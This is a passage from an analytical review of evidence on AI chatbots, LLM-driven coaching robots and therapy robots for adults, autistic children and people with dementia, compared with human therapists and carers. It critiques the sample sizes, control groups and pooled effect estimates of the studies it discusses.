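The correlation may understate how much skill matters. Therapists in research studies are usually trained and supervised, so few are bad enough to reveal the harm that an incompetent therapist would do. Patients also affect the scores. A withdrawn or hostile patient can make a good therapist look clumsy, and may recover slowly whoever provides the treatment. An AI may also fail in ways that therapists rarely do, in which case a correlation found among humans would be a poor guide to it. Still, a high score on the scale does not show that patients will recover.

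One session also leaves out much of what therapists do. In a course of CBT, the therapist reviews last week's homework, finds out why if the patient avoided it, and changes the plan if a technique isn't working. She may have to repair the relationship after pushing too hard. A first meeting with a mildly distressed student requires none of this. It also rarely involves severe hopelessness or suicide risk, where a mistake could do the most harm.

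Typing puts the therapist at a further disadvantage. She can't hear the patient's voice shake or see him look away when she mentions his brother, and she can't respond with her tone of voice or a silence. She also types more slowly than she speaks. If she types 40 words a minute for half of a 45-minute session, she can write 900 words, whereas she could speak more than 3,000 in that time at 140 words a minute. An LLM isn't disadvantaged by working in text, and it can write a long, well-organised reply in seconds.

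This comparison is fair for a service that already works by text, since its therapists have to type anyway, but it doesn't fairly test whether an AI is as good as a therapist in the same room. The study by Herbener and colleagues may come closest to that, because the earlier studies used a scale meant for recorded sessions, so their therapists had probably been talking to their patients. It found the smallest difference between AI and therapists.

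## Do robot coaches improve adults' well-being, and does having a body help?

People tend to like robot coaches and often feel calmer after a session with one. It is much less clear whether the robots improve well-being over weeks or months, because most studies had no comparison group without a robot. Having a body seems to matter less than robot designers hoped. When researchers gave people the same exercises with and without a robot, the robot rarely improved the results.

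Almost all the participants were healthy adults, unlike the autistic children and people with dementia who have taken part in many other robot studies.

### One coach, in person and through a robot

The closest comparison of a robot with a person comes from a five-week mindfulness course run by Bodala and colleagues, who randomly assigned 18 University of Cambridge staff and students to two groups of nine. An experienced coach led one group in person and the other through the robot Pepper, speaking and moving through it from another room.

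After each session, participants rated their coach on scales from 1 to 5. The human coach averaged above 4 every week for both the impression he made and how easy he was to talk to. Ratings of the robot were more mixed. People liked it and thought it intelligent, as one would expect with a person supplying its words, but they did not find it very humanlike or lively. Their ratings of its movement and conversation rose over the five weeks, so the robot did not lose its appeal as the novelty wore off.

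The 2020 paper doesn't report a statistical test comparing the human coach with the robot. Axelsson and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the mindfulness study, later wrote that the human coach was rated significantly higher. They may have relied on a version of the study published in 2021. The gap is plausible, but the coach wasn't the only difference between the groups. Seven of the nine people with the human coach were women, compared with three of the nine with the robot.

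Most of these ratings are opinions of the coach and don't show whether anyone's well-being improved. The only questions about participants' own state were how relaxed and calm they had felt at the beginning and end of the session. Both groups reported feeling significantly better by the end. But they answered all the questions afterward, so they were recalling how they had felt 40 minutes earlier, and people who have just finished meditating may expect to feel calmer. Neither group's answers improved from week to week.

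Because a person did the coaching, the study tests only how much people mind a robot taking the place of the coach's body. It had no group that met the same coach on a video call, which would have been the natural comparison. A teleoperated robot also saves no staff time, since the coach was busy for the whole session either way. He reported a heavier workload when using the robot and its headset.

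*Effects of Cognitive Behavioral Stress Management Delivered by a Virtual Human* (2022) compared a human therapist with an animated figure on a screen, rather than a robot. Researchers in New Zealand randomly assigned 43 stressed women to a single 90-minute session with the figure, with a trainee health psychologist on Zoom, or with an online manual. All three covered the same material on recognising stress and breathing deeply. Software tracked each woman's speech and facial expressions, and the figure responded with nods and expressions of its own.

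Stress fell in all three groups. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average fell from 62 before the session to 28 just after it, and was 45 two weeks later. The groups did not differ significantly, but the researchers analysed only 12 to 14 women in each, so they could have reliably detected only a very large difference, of more than one standard deviation.

Neither the psychologist nor the animated figure did better than the manual, though the researchers had expected both to. As in the Stockholm trial of written feedback, the human helper added no measurable benefit, so it proves little that the figure did as well as she did. The trial also had no untreated group, and at least one author was affiliated with Soul Machines, the company that makes the figure.

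### Robots that run the sessions themselves

A robot that works without a hidden operator is a better test of automated coaching. Of the studies in the table, only the breathing study has a conventional control group, and that group also spent its time with a robot.

| Robot and exercise | Participants | Sessions | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jibo, positive psychology | 35 students | seven, where they lived | no comparison group mentioned in later summaries |
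| Pepper, mindful breathing | 230 people on a university campus | one, about 10 minutes | small talk with the same robot |
| Pepper, positive psychology | 20 students and university members | one, about 30 minutes | other versions of the same robot |
| QT or Misty, positive psychology | 26 employees | four, weekly | each other |
| QT with an LLM, positive psychology | 17 employees | four, weekly | nothing |

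Jeong and colleagues put Jibo, a small tabletop robot, in students' accommodation for a week. According to Axelsson and colleagues, the students' mood, well-being and readiness to change all improved. This before-and-after improvement is weak evidence, because students' moods change with deadlines and weekends, and a new robot is exciting in itself.

The students who were more prone to worry and less conscientious gained less. If that held up, it would be a serious limitation, since anxious people most need help. Bodala and colleagues also found that people who were more prone to worry rated their sessions with the robot lower. But their robot group had only nine people, and they tested five personality traits against several ratings, so chance could easily have produced the link.

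The breathing study was a pilot randomised trial with a fully programmed Pepper robot. The robot explained mindful breathing, guided people through it for one minute and then let them practise alone for another. In the control group, it talked about itself and asked questions such as which season people liked best. People gave the breathing exercise moderate ratings for enjoyment, usefulness and how likely they were to repeat it. Because both groups met the robot, the trial could test the effect of the exercise but not of the robot. Two minutes of breathing is also too little to change anyone's well-being for long.

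Axelsson and colleagues had each participant talk to three versions of the robot Pepper, in random order. One followed a fixed script. Another adjusted its replies to the person's facial expressions, using software trained on other people. The third did the same, but its software also learned from that person's face as they talked. Participants preferred the third version on most ratings, although they still thought the robot's skills needed work. These ratings are useful to someone building a robot, but they don't show that any version improved people's well-being.

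#### A scripted robot and an LLM robot in the same workplace

The same Cambridge group ran both workplace studies at Cambridge Consultants, a technology company. In the first, employees met a robot in a meeting room once a week, recalled a good experience or something they were grateful for, and answered its follow-up questions. The robot followed a script. The University of Cambridge reported in March 2023 that employees said the exercises were helpful, but that many had hoped for a real conversation.

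*VITA* (Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes, 2023), the paper on the second study, reports that employees' well-being did not improve significantly. The VITA system lets a robot choose its next move and uses an LLM, GPT-3.5, to word it. While the employee talks, the robot's camera and microphone track how positive their expression is and how long they speak. A learning algorithm then chooses whether to summarise what the person said, ask a follow-up question, or ask for another example. The robot sends the matching instruction to the LLM and speaks the reply. The session ends after eight rounds, or about ten minutes.

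The researchers first trained the algorithm on recordings of a human coach with five people, and it kept adapting to each employee. Separate software checked the employee's speech and the LLM's text for inappropriate content, which slowed the robot's replies.

Seventeen employees with at most mild anxiety or depression completed four weekly sessions. Their scores rose significantly on four of the six Ryff scales of well-being. Median scores rose from 5 to 13 for personal growth, from 8 to 17 for relationships with others, and from 7 to 14 for purpose.

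Scores that double in a month, after about 40 minutes of conversation in total, are hard to believe. Ryff scores usually change slowly, and these healthy employees would normally score fairly well to begin with. They may have understood the questions differently the second time, or the scoring may have been faulty. The study had no control group, so we can't tell whether employees who never met the robot would have shown the same rise.

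Spitale and colleagues present the result as an advance on the earlier robots, whose users had not improved. They may be right, since an LLM can respond to what people say, unlike the script. But the two workplace studies took place at different times, and nobody randomly assigned employees to the scripted robot or the LLM version. The only direct comparison of the versions was a pilot with four people, who disliked the scripted robot most.

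The conversations did seem smoother than those with the earlier scripted robot, which had 15 to 20 awkward moments per session, each lasting about ten seconds. These included the robot interrupting or leaving a long silence. The new system's automatic detector found no such moments in four weeks, but when the researchers watched five recordings, they found about three per session, each lasting around three seconds.

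The same 17 employees gave interviews afterward, and 11 joined a group discussion. *Appropriateness of LLM-equipped Robotic Well-being Coach Language in the Workplace* (Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes, 2024) reports that many of their complaints were about questions that were relevant but shallow. One man mentioned playing some guitar and felt pressured when the robot asked how often he practised. When a woman brought up her dancing, the robot asked about technique but not about how dancing made her feel. She said another of her sessions felt like a job interview. The robot used GPT-3.5, and a newer model might do better.

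### What people expect from a robot's appearance

The first workplace study also tested whether a robot's form matters. Some employees worked with QT, a childlike humanoid about 90 cm tall, and others with Misty, a toy-like robot 36 cm tall. Both robots used the same voice, facial expressions and script. Employees who worked with Misty reported a better working relationship with their coach and a more positive overall impression of it.

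The researchers think QT disappointed people because it looked like a person, which led them to expect that it could converse like one, while they expected less of the simpler-looking Misty. This explanation fits the interviews, in which the most common complaint was that the robot did not live up to expectations. But the two robots also differed in size, and with about 13 people per robot, the finding needs repeating.

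If the explanation is right, the best form for a robot depends on how well it can talk. A humanoid with an LLM might meet the expectations that QT didn't, which is partly why the researchers chose QT for the VITA study. They left Misty out of that study, so they couldn't test the idea.

A robot's role may matter as well as its looks. Jeong and colleagues later compared robots acting as an assistant, a coach and a companion, and users formed the strongest alliance with the companion, according to Spitale and colleagues. This finding concerns liking and trust, which may or may not lead to better well-being.

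### The same exercises with and without a robot

To test whether a body helps, researchers need to keep the exercises the same and change only what delivers them. Three studies tried to do this, but each also changed something else.

#### Training against negative interpretations

A depressed person whose friend hasn't replied to a message may assume the friend is angry. In interpretation bias modification, people practise reaching less negative conclusions about ambiguous situations like this one. *Advanced robot interfaces are unnecessary for effective psychological health interventions* (2026) tested a version in which people also pictured the situations vividly. Researchers randomly assigned 49 young adults with depressive symptoms to six sessions over two weeks with a text chatbot, an audio bot or a telepresence robot that used video. Eighteen others received nothing.

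Depression fell by 1.11 to 1.33 standard deviations with all three interfaces, and negative interpretations fell by about 40%. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were at least 38 times more likely if the interfaces did not differ than if they did. That is surprisingly strong evidence from groups of about 16 people. But the ratio depends on how big a difference the researchers considered likely beforehand, so a modest advantage for one interface is still possible.

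People who enjoyed the experience showed much larger drops in negative interpretations (d above 3). The researchers conclude that user experience matters more than a rich interface. But an effect that large is implausible, and people may have enjoyed the sessions more because they were getting better.

The title is broader than the evidence supports. Telepresence robots are usually built around a screen and designed to let a distant person be seen and heard. The one in this study is quite different from a robot that gestures, breathes or sits on a desk like a pet. The training is also highly structured, so a companionable robot had little to add. The study is good evidence that sound and video are unnecessary for this kind of exercise, but weaker evidence about open-ended conversation.

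#### Meditation led by a robot or a recording

Huang, Cheung and Hoorn (2023), in *Loving-kindness and walking meditation with a robot*, had 142 healthy young adults in Hong Kong meditate or rest for ten minutes. Some did loving-kindness meditation, directing warm wishes toward particular people, and others did walking meditation, walking on the spot in front of a video of a park. Either a NAO robot or an audio recording guided each meditation group, using a similar script, and a fifth group rested. Each group had 28 or 29 people.

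The researchers had predicted that the robot would strengthen the effects, but in their abstract they attribute the benefits to the audio versions. Both kinds of audio-guided meditation made people more open to new experiences, and the loving-kindness recording also improved their mood. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that the meditations worked whether the robot or the recording led them. The two accounts differ on whether the robot worked, but neither reports that it worked better than a recording.

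The robot's voice may have put it at a disadvantage. NAO used its built-in speech, while the recordings used a more natural synthetic voice from Google, and voice matters a good deal when people are sitting still and listening. The benefits of such a short exercise are also uncertain, since ten minutes of rest worked as well as meditation in an earlier online pilot with 44 people.

#### A robot, a chatbot and a worksheet

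Kian and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, because students used the systems in their own rooms for two weeks. Fourteen had a robot called Blossom, which has a crocheted grey cover and raises and lowers its head as if breathing. Twelve had a text chatbot running on the same LLM, GPT-3.5, and 12 filled in ordinary CBT worksheets online. Everyone typed their answers, and the robot read its replies aloud. The exercises were compulsory for the first eight days and optional for the last seven.

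On a 45-item questionnaire about general distress, the worksheet group's average score fell from 64 to 46 (d = 1.22) and the robot group's from 67 to 59 (d = 0.60). The chatbot group's average barely changed. Kian and colleagues suggest that the chatbot had the "worst of both worlds" because it lacked both the worksheets' clinical track record and the robot's physical presence.

The robot group improved significantly and the chatbot group did not, but that doesn't mean the robot worked significantly better than the chatbot. Based on the paper's figures, robot users improved by about 7 points more than chatbot users, with an interval from roughly 8 points less to 22 points more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The worksheet group's lead of about 9 points over the robot group could also be due to chance.

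The groups were also unequal before the first session, when the chatbot group scored significantly lower on an anxiety scale (47) than the robot group (66). The chatbot group was also less distressed in general, though not significantly, which left it less room to improve. Kian and colleagues don't report assigning students at random. They suggest that some of the robot group's anxiety was nervousness about meeting the robot.

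The short-term results have the same problem. Anxiety fell significantly during sessions on five of the eight compulsory days in the robot group, on two in the chatbot group and on none in the worksheet group. People who start a session nervous about a robot will probably calm down as they get used to it. When the researchers adjusted for how anxious people were beforehand, the chatbot did as well as the robot. Anxiety after a session was 6.7 points lower with the chatbot than with worksheets, and 6.3 points lower with the robot.

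The worksheets had the best result over two weeks and the worst immediately after each session. This may be because a worksheet makes people do the thinking themselves, which is tiring at the time but teaches them more. It could also be chance, since the worksheet group's distress scores came from only 11 people. The study took place at the end of a semester and had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from exams ending.

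#### Did the robot get people to open up?

Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, analysed transcripts from what appears to be the same study, with the same numbers of robot and chatbot users. Four trained students labelled whether each message participants typed revealed personal feelings, opinions or judgements, and whether the person was actively engaged in the exercise.

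Between the first day and the last, the share of messages that revealed such feelings rose from 27% to 42% with the robot and fell from 20% to 12% with the chatbot. Active engagement rose from 84% to 90% with the robot and fell from 79% to 69% with the chatbot. Both differences in trend were statistically significant. Sharing plain facts about oneself did not follow this pattern.

This is the best evidence that a robot changes how people behave in an exercise, but it is limited to 26 people and two days out of fifteen. The robot group was also more anxious at the start, so they may have had more to disclose.

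It is also unclear how much disclosure helps. Researchers have linked it to better results in human therapy, perhaps because it builds trust with the therapist. But the students with worksheets had nobody to confide in, and their distress fell the most.

Only the robot spoke, so its voice alone might explain the difference. Kian and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a chatbot that talks. They left it out because people may find a voice without a body unnatural. That is probably less of a concern now that talking to AI is common.

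### Presence, routine and commitment

Supporters of robot coaches have three main reasons to think that a body should help.

One is presence, meaning that people react to a robot in the room somewhat as they would to another person. Kian and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, in which physical robots did better than on-screen characters at a wide range of tasks, especially those that depend on a relationship. Their own interviews fit this. A chatbot user said, "There is nobody there. It's just a bot", while a robot user compared Blossom to "a friend or a pet". The chatbot and the robot used the same LLM, but the robot's users complained less about its faults.

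Huang, Cheung and Hoorn describe two more studies that favour robots. In one, young people with strong negative feelings preferred telling a robot about them to writing them down, and felt better afterward. In the other, people benefited more from talking to a robot than from writing a diary or posting on social media. Both studies compare speaking to a robot with writing, so the benefit may come from speaking aloud, whoever is listening. Hatice Gunes, who led the Cambridge workplace research, similarly says in the university's announcement that speaking out loud "even to a robot" can help.

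A body might also help people keep up a routine, because a robot on the desk is harder to forget than an app on a phone. Several of Blossom's users said that seeing it reminded them to do the exercises. Yet in the optional week, they did the exercises on an average of 2.1 days, compared with 3.7 for chatbot users and 1.1 for worksheet users. These differences weren't statistically significant, but they don't support the idea that a robot keeps people practising longer than a chatbot does. The chatbot may have been easier to keep using because people carry their phones with them, while the robot stays in the bedroom.

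Spitale and colleagues argue that a robot also provides a set time and place for coaching, which a phone app can't. In the workplace studies, though, the researchers booked the meeting room and arranged the weekly appointments. An employee might have benefited as much from sitting in that room with a laptop, or alone with a notebook.

The remaining reason is commitment, since a human helper may give people the feeling of having someone to answer to. Students in the chatbot and worksheet groups gave lack of accountability as a reason for stopping, and nobody in the robot group did. Kian and colleagues think the robot's users may have felt some obligation to it "even if they did not act on it". But one user said that "a robot that cute doesn't give as much authority as a licensed therapist."

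Each Blossom cost about $450 to build, including its small computer, and the researchers had only 15, which limited the size of the study. They also had to visit students to set the robots up and recruit people who lived near campus in case something broke. A chatbot has no body to build, set up or repair, so for most services a robot would have to do clearly better to justify the extra money and work.

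Two weeks is also too short to tell whether people bond with a robot or simply enjoy a new gadget. Bodala and colleagues saw no loss of interest over five weeks, but an experienced coach operated their robot and could ask people how they had been getting on and remember their answers. Blossom stored nothing from one session to the next, but it sometimes suggested discussing something next time, and some students believed it could remember.

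## Do robots match human therapists and carers for autistic children and people with dementia?

In several small trials, autistic children made about as much progress with a robot as with a human therapist. A therapist was also present during the robot sessions, so these trials don't show that a robot can do the job alone. For people with dementia, a robot pet may slightly ease agitation and similar symptoms, but researchers have seldom compared one with a person who gives the same amount of attention.

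Most randomised trials of social robots have involved autistic children or people with dementia. When Robinson and colleagues searched in 2018, they found nine trials with autistic children and 12 with older adults. Half of the trials in their review had 34 participants or fewer. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, found 34 papers reporting trials with 2,476 people, including nine papers on autism and 14 on dementia or milder cognitive problems. There were fewer than 34 separate trials, because 11 of the papers describe just four groups of participants.

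### A robot as the therapy partner

Autistic people communicate and relate to others differently from most people, and often have repetitive habits or intense, narrow interests. *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that one in 127 people worldwide was autistic in 2021.

Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues (2020) report in *The DREAM Dataset* that applied behaviour analysis is the autism treatment with the most consistent evidence. In one common form, a therapist asks the child to do something specific, rewards the child for doing it, and demonstrates or helps if the child doesn't. Children need a great deal of this practice, which takes a lot of therapists' time, so researchers have tried giving part of the work to robots.

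The most substantial test was a European project that ran two randomised trials in Romania, described in *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025). In one trial, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 had 12 sessions in a clinic. In the other, 63 children with an average age of 5.9 had five sessions with simpler equipment meant for schools or homes. Outcomes with the robot were equivalent to those of standard treatment in both trials. In the clinic trial, the children with the robot were also significantly more engaged.

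In the clinic sessions Billing and colleagues describe, the child sat at a table opposite either a NAO robot or a human partner. Both taught the same three skills with the same scripts. To teach imitation, the robot or person pushed a toy car or waved goodbye, asked the child to do the same, waited, and then praised the child or suggested trying again. After three failed attempts, a therapist sitting at the side of the table helped.

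Another skill was joint attention, which means looking at what someone else is looking at. At the easiest level, the partner looked at a picture, pointed to it and said "look". At the hardest level, the partner only looked at it. The third skill was turn-taking, which the child practised on a touchscreen, for example by waiting while the partner chose a favourite colour.

NAO followed its script automatically. Cameras and depth sensors tracked the child's gaze and movements, and software judged whether the child had responded correctly. A second therapist sat behind the child, checked those judgements and corrected the robot's responses when necessary. In the ordinary sessions, one therapist was the child's partner and another was at the side. The robot took over the partner's role but saved no staff time, because its sessions also needed two therapists.

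The simpler version saves time. *DREAM Lite* (Mazel and Matu, 2021) describes a set-up that has no external cameras and needs only one therapist, who controls NAO from a tablet. This is probably the set-up used in the trial with 63 children. But without the cameras the robot can decide much less for itself, so the therapist has to watch the child, judge the response and choose what the robot does next.

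### How strong is the evidence of equivalence?

To show equivalence, researchers must rule out a difference larger than a set margin in either direction, whereas a non-inferiority trial only has to rule out that the new treatment is worse by more than the margin. David and colleagues call the outcomes equivalent in their abstract without stating a margin there, which matters in a trial this small. With about 35 children per group, a simple comparison of final scores gives a 95% confidence interval that extends almost half a standard deviation either side of the result. Even if both groups had the same average final score, children could still learn noticeably less with the robot. Adjusting for starting scores narrows the interval, but probably not enough to rule out a small loss.

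The main measure in the clinic trial was the ADOS, a diagnostic assessment poorly suited to tracking change over a few weeks. The children also had little time to change, since Billing and colleagues describe 306 hours of recordings for 61 children, or about five hours each. If neither treatment had much effect in that time, the two groups would look alike regardless of how good the robot was.

According to *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills* (Hille, 2026), the researchers themselves pointed out that they had no untreated group. Without one, an improvement over several weeks doesn't prove that either treatment worked, because young children develop quickly and get used to being tested.

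There is also some doubt about which children were in the analysis. Billing and colleagues report that 70 children entered the two groups and that nine left after the first assessment, some because they already had the skills. The 2025 paper reports 69 children. If its analysis includes most of the nine, these untreated children would make the groups look more alike.

It is unclear what "standard treatment" was in the trial with simpler equipment. Mazel and Matu describe a comparison group that spent two weeks in its ordinary special-education classes while waiting for the robot. Two of the five sessions were assessments, and the other three were training sessions of about 30 minutes each. If this is the trial that David and colleagues published, equal outcomes might mean only that about 90 minutes with a robot added nothing measurable to school. However, Hille reports that children in this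 trial imitated a robot better than they imitated a human, so the final design may have included sessions with a person.

The engagement result is easier to accept. *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* (Byford) reports that researchers measured engagement by smiling and eye contact, and that children with the robot were less likely to lose interest in the training. The extra engagement didn't lead to better outcomes over 12 sessions, but it might in a longer course of therapy if it kept children willing to practise.

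### Other trials with a matched human

Chung, Sin and Chow randomly assigned 60 autistic children aged 5 to 11 to three groups, as Hedrih (2025) reports in *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children*. One group had 12 weekly sessions of social games, stories, singing and dancing with a therapist and a NAO robot. Another had the same programme with a therapist alone, and the third had no treatment.

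On the ADOS, the robot group improved more in communication and social interaction than either of the other groups. Parents saw more improvement in both treated groups than in the untreated one, but their ratings of the two treated groups did not differ significantly. The comparison with the untreated group suggests that the programme itself had an effect, which makes this trial more informative than the Romanian ones. But the robot group also had a therapist, so the trial tested whether a robot can improve on a therapist's work, not whether it can replace the therapist.

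The Dutch trial *Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism* (Van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues, 2021) compared an established autism therapy with and without a robot. According to the review *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, 25 children had the therapy alone, 25 had it with a NAO robot, and 23 had standard care. Social communication improved most in the group with the robot.

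Smaller studies show less added benefit from robots. Kim and Jeon describe one with 15 children in which eye contact improved about equally with a robot and with a therapist. In another, autism symptoms improved by similar amounts in the two groups.

#### The iCub trial

The boldest claim for a robot comes from a trial in Genoa on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. According to *Simulating Social Cognition*, 32 autistic children, with an average age of 7.5, worked with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, to act out everyday scenes such as ordering in a café. Each child had both the robot training and standard therapy, one after the other. This crossover design needs fewer participants because each child serves as their own comparison.

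The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Using robots-assisted training to boost social skills in children with autism* (2025), describes a further control, in which a trained clinician imitated the robot's behaviour to separate the effect of the robot from that of the exercises. The assessors did not know which training a child had received. *Enhancing theory of mind in autism through humanoid robot interaction* reports that social understanding improved significantly with the robot and did not improve with standard therapy or with the clinician.

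It would be surprising if therapists running the same exercises achieved nothing. A clinician who imitates a robot is probably less helpful than one who behaves normally, and the same may have been true of the Chinese undergraduates who posed as a chatbot. The crossover is also a problem, because a child doesn't forget a social skill during a break of one or two weeks. Children who had the robot first may have started standard therapy with less left to gain, which would make the therapy look worse than it is.

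The researchers also registered the trial in May 2025, after the last child joined in December 2023, so the registry can't be used to check what they planned beforehand. It lists 46 children, 14 more than the published analysis included.

The same group later tried a cheaper robot. In *Sally and… Cozmo?* (2025), Ghiglino, Floris and colleagues had 14 children practise theory-of-mind puzzles with a toy robot that a therapist controlled. In the best-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. The children's theory-of-mind scores improved more with the toy than with standard therapy. But practising these puzzles may raise a child's test score without making it easier to join in other children's games.

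#### A live dog and a robot dog

Some therapists use animals to encourage children to interact. Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen (2025), in *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted versus robot dog-assisted*, studied 65 children aged 7 to 16 with autism or Down syndrome. Twenty-four had five sessions with a live dog, 21 had five similar sessions with a robot dog that responded to what they did and said, and 20 had no treatment. Parents filled in questionnaires.

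This design tests whether the animal has to be alive, not whether a robot can replace a therapist. Unlike the Romanian trials, it includes an untreated group. But with groups this small, the trial could reliably detect only a large difference between the dogs' effects, more than about 0.8 standard deviations.

### Do the skills carry over to people?

Therapy is of little use to an autistic child who can take turns with a robot but not with a classmate. Kim and Jeon say it is unresolved whether skills learned with robots carry over to people.

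Skills that autistic children learn with robots may not carry over to people. Robots appeal to many of these children because they are simpler and more predictable than people. NAO, for example, simulates looking at something by turning its head, so a child who has learned to follow the robot's head may still miss a classmate's glance.

The best way to check whether children can use a skill with people is to have a robot teach it and a person test it. Mazel and Matu's trial did this, with a human partner for the tests of imitation, joint attention and turn-taking. If it is the published trial, the results reflect what the children could do with a person, though only within days of the training. Parents' ratings in the trial by Chung and colleagues are also useful, because parents see their children outside the therapy room. They suggest that children who practised with a robot did about as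 well in daily life as those who practised with a therapist alone. However, parents knew whether their child had been treated, and the researchers didn't check whether the gains lasted.

Two older American trials in the review by Robinson and colleagues had different results. In one, 24 children each spent six minutes with a small robot called Pleo, six with an adult and six with a computer game. They said more to another adult in the room while playing with the robot than during the other activities, so the robot seems to have given them something to talk about.

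In the other study, 36 children had 32 sessions over eight weeks. Children who played movement games with robots paid less attention to the people around them than children who sang and played similar games with adults. They also spoke to people less often without prompting, and showed less pleasure in the middle and later sessions. This casts some doubt on the engagement result from Romania, where the children had far fewer sessions. A robot that excites children in the first few weeks may later bore them, or may draw their attention away from the people in the room.

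Han and colleagues list short follow-up as a recurring weakness of research on autism technology, and warn that developers may pay too little attention to what autistic people want. For example, several trials count eye contact as progress, but a child may look at people more often without finding their company any easier.

### The robot seal in care homes

Dementia gradually damages memory and thinking, and many people who have it also become agitated, anxious or apathetic. Carers can often calm someone by sitting with them, but many care homes are short of staff. Paro, the furry robot seal, responds to touch and sound by moving and making noises. A resident who can no longer follow a conversation can still stroke it and get a response.

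The largest trial, by Moyle and colleagues in Australia, had 415 participants. It compared Paro, a robotic seal, with usual care and with a plush version that had its robotic functions disabled. The plush version is a good control because it is just as soft and someone still has to bring it to the resident. If residents improve equally with both, the motors and sensors are unnecessary. Residents looked and talked more with the working seal than with the plush one, but the working seal had no clear advantage in improving their mood or calming them.

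Kim and Jeon used only the comparison with usual care, which covered 271 residents. Agitation scores were 1.89 points lower with Paro (interval from 5.81 points lower to 2.02 higher). Elsewhere in their paper, they attribute the same figures to a trial in Hong Kong, so at least one attribution is wrong.

Neither of Moyle and colleagues' control groups had a person giving residents equal attention, and such groups are rare in this research. *Social robots in advanced dementia* (2015) came closer to including one. Therapists ran sessions with a robot or a trained dog, while a control group used the same materials without a robot or dog. The robot NAO talked, sang and danced to a script that the therapist could pause, repeat or skip. According to Kim and Jeon, in the nursing-home part of the study, total neuropsychiatric symptom scores did not improve more with robots than without them.

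Comparing robots with human carers matters because robot sessions also take staff time. Kim and Jeon found the most consistent results when trained staff ran Paro sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, two or three times a week, for at least ten weeks. That is 40 to 90 minutes of staff time a week. A fair test would have the same staff spend as much time with other residents, perhaps talking or looking at photographs. Without such a group, any advantage over usual care could come from the extra human company.

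Results for other companion robots are mixed. In a four-month trial in care homes, residents with Joy for All robot pets had far fewer neuropsychiatric symptoms than those without (g = 1.05). In a trial with 220 older adults, a social robot had no detectable benefit for depression or frailty. In a 12-week Norwegian study of Paro, residents were less depressed at follow-up, but quality of life improved only among those with severe dementia. The improvement in quality of life could be chance, since it comes from one subgroup and the overall result was not significant.

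### What the pooled trials show

Kim and Jeon pooled results from 20 of their 34 trials on seven outcomes. In the table, positive numbers favour the robot.

| Outcome | Trials | People | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 650 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 | −0.42 to 1.30 |
| Stress and pain | 6 | 504 | 0.53 | −0.48 to 1.53 | −1.57 to 2.62 |
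| Social communication | 5 | 151 | 0.45 | −0.52 to 1.42 | −1.66 to 2.56 |
| Agitation | 4 | 484 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 | −0.26 to 0.89 |
| Depression | 7 | 620 | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 | −0.36 to 0.76 |
| Cognitive function | 4 | 461 | 0.18 | −0.62 to 0.98 | −1.11 to 1.47 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 472 | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 | −0.86 to 1.16 |

All seven averages favour robots, but only the one for neuropsychiatric symptoms (such as agitation, anxiety and apathy) is statistically significant. All the trials in that average involved people with dementia.

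#### Average effects and effects in a new place

A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average effect, but a care home manager needs to know the likely effect in their own home. Homes differ in their residents, staff and use of the robot, so the true effect will be larger in some than in others. A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect in a new setting will probably fall.

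The interval combines two kinds of uncertainty. For neuropsychiatric symptoms, the average of 0.44 has a standard error of about 0.157, and the true effects appear to vary between trials with a standard deviation of about 0.297. Squaring both numbers, adding them and taking the square root gives 0.336. With only six trials, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval extends about 0.86 either side of 0.44, from −0.42 to 1.30.

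The robots therefore seem to help on average, but in a new care home they could help a great deal, do nothing or make symptoms somewhat worse. On the same assumptions, about one new setting in eight would see no benefit or some harm. More trials would estimate the average more precisely but would not reduce the variation between care homes. If that variation stayed as large as it now appears, the prediction interval would be about −0.14 to 1.02 even if the average were known to be exactly 0.44. These limits are rough because six trials are too few to measure the variation well.

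#### A fragile result

Even the average is unreliable. Kim and Jeon repeated the analysis six times, leaving out a different trial each time, and the result was significant only once. In one of the trials, with 61 people, the table shows anxiety and depression scores rising more with Paro than without it, but the conclusion reports less anxiety. Kim and Jeon assumed the numbers in the table meant improvement. Without that trial, the average is 0.40, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.91.

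The results for neuropsychiatric symptoms and agitation also overlap. All four trials in the agitation analysis are in the neuropsychiatric analysis too, and three of them contributed results from the same scale to both. The two favourable averages therefore do not independently confirm each other.

Kim and Jeon rated none of the 34 trials at low risk of bias, mainly because residents and staff can tell when a robot is being used. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low for neuropsychiatric symptoms and very low for all other outcomes. They conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use, and that robots should supplement human care rather than replace it.

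For autism, the pooled average of 0.45 is also hard to interpret because at least one of the five trials compared a robot with a therapist. In such a trial, an effect of zero would suggest that the robot did about as well as the therapist, not that it did nothing. The review includes only papers published up to 2024, so it omits the two Romanian trials, whose 132 children would almost double the 151 in this analysis.

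## Do people trust or depend on automated coaches too much?

Some people probably do, but it is hard to say how many. In trials lasting up to four weeks, chatbots seldom made people lonelier or more depressed, but some made people more attached to them and more inclined to take personal problems to an AI. Longer studies link heavy use with loneliness and lower well-being without showing which causes which. Almost all of this research concerns general chatbots such as ChatGPT, or companion chatbots, which people use for company. Much less research covers chatbots built for therapy, and even less covers robots.

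### Frequent use, overreliance and misplaced trust

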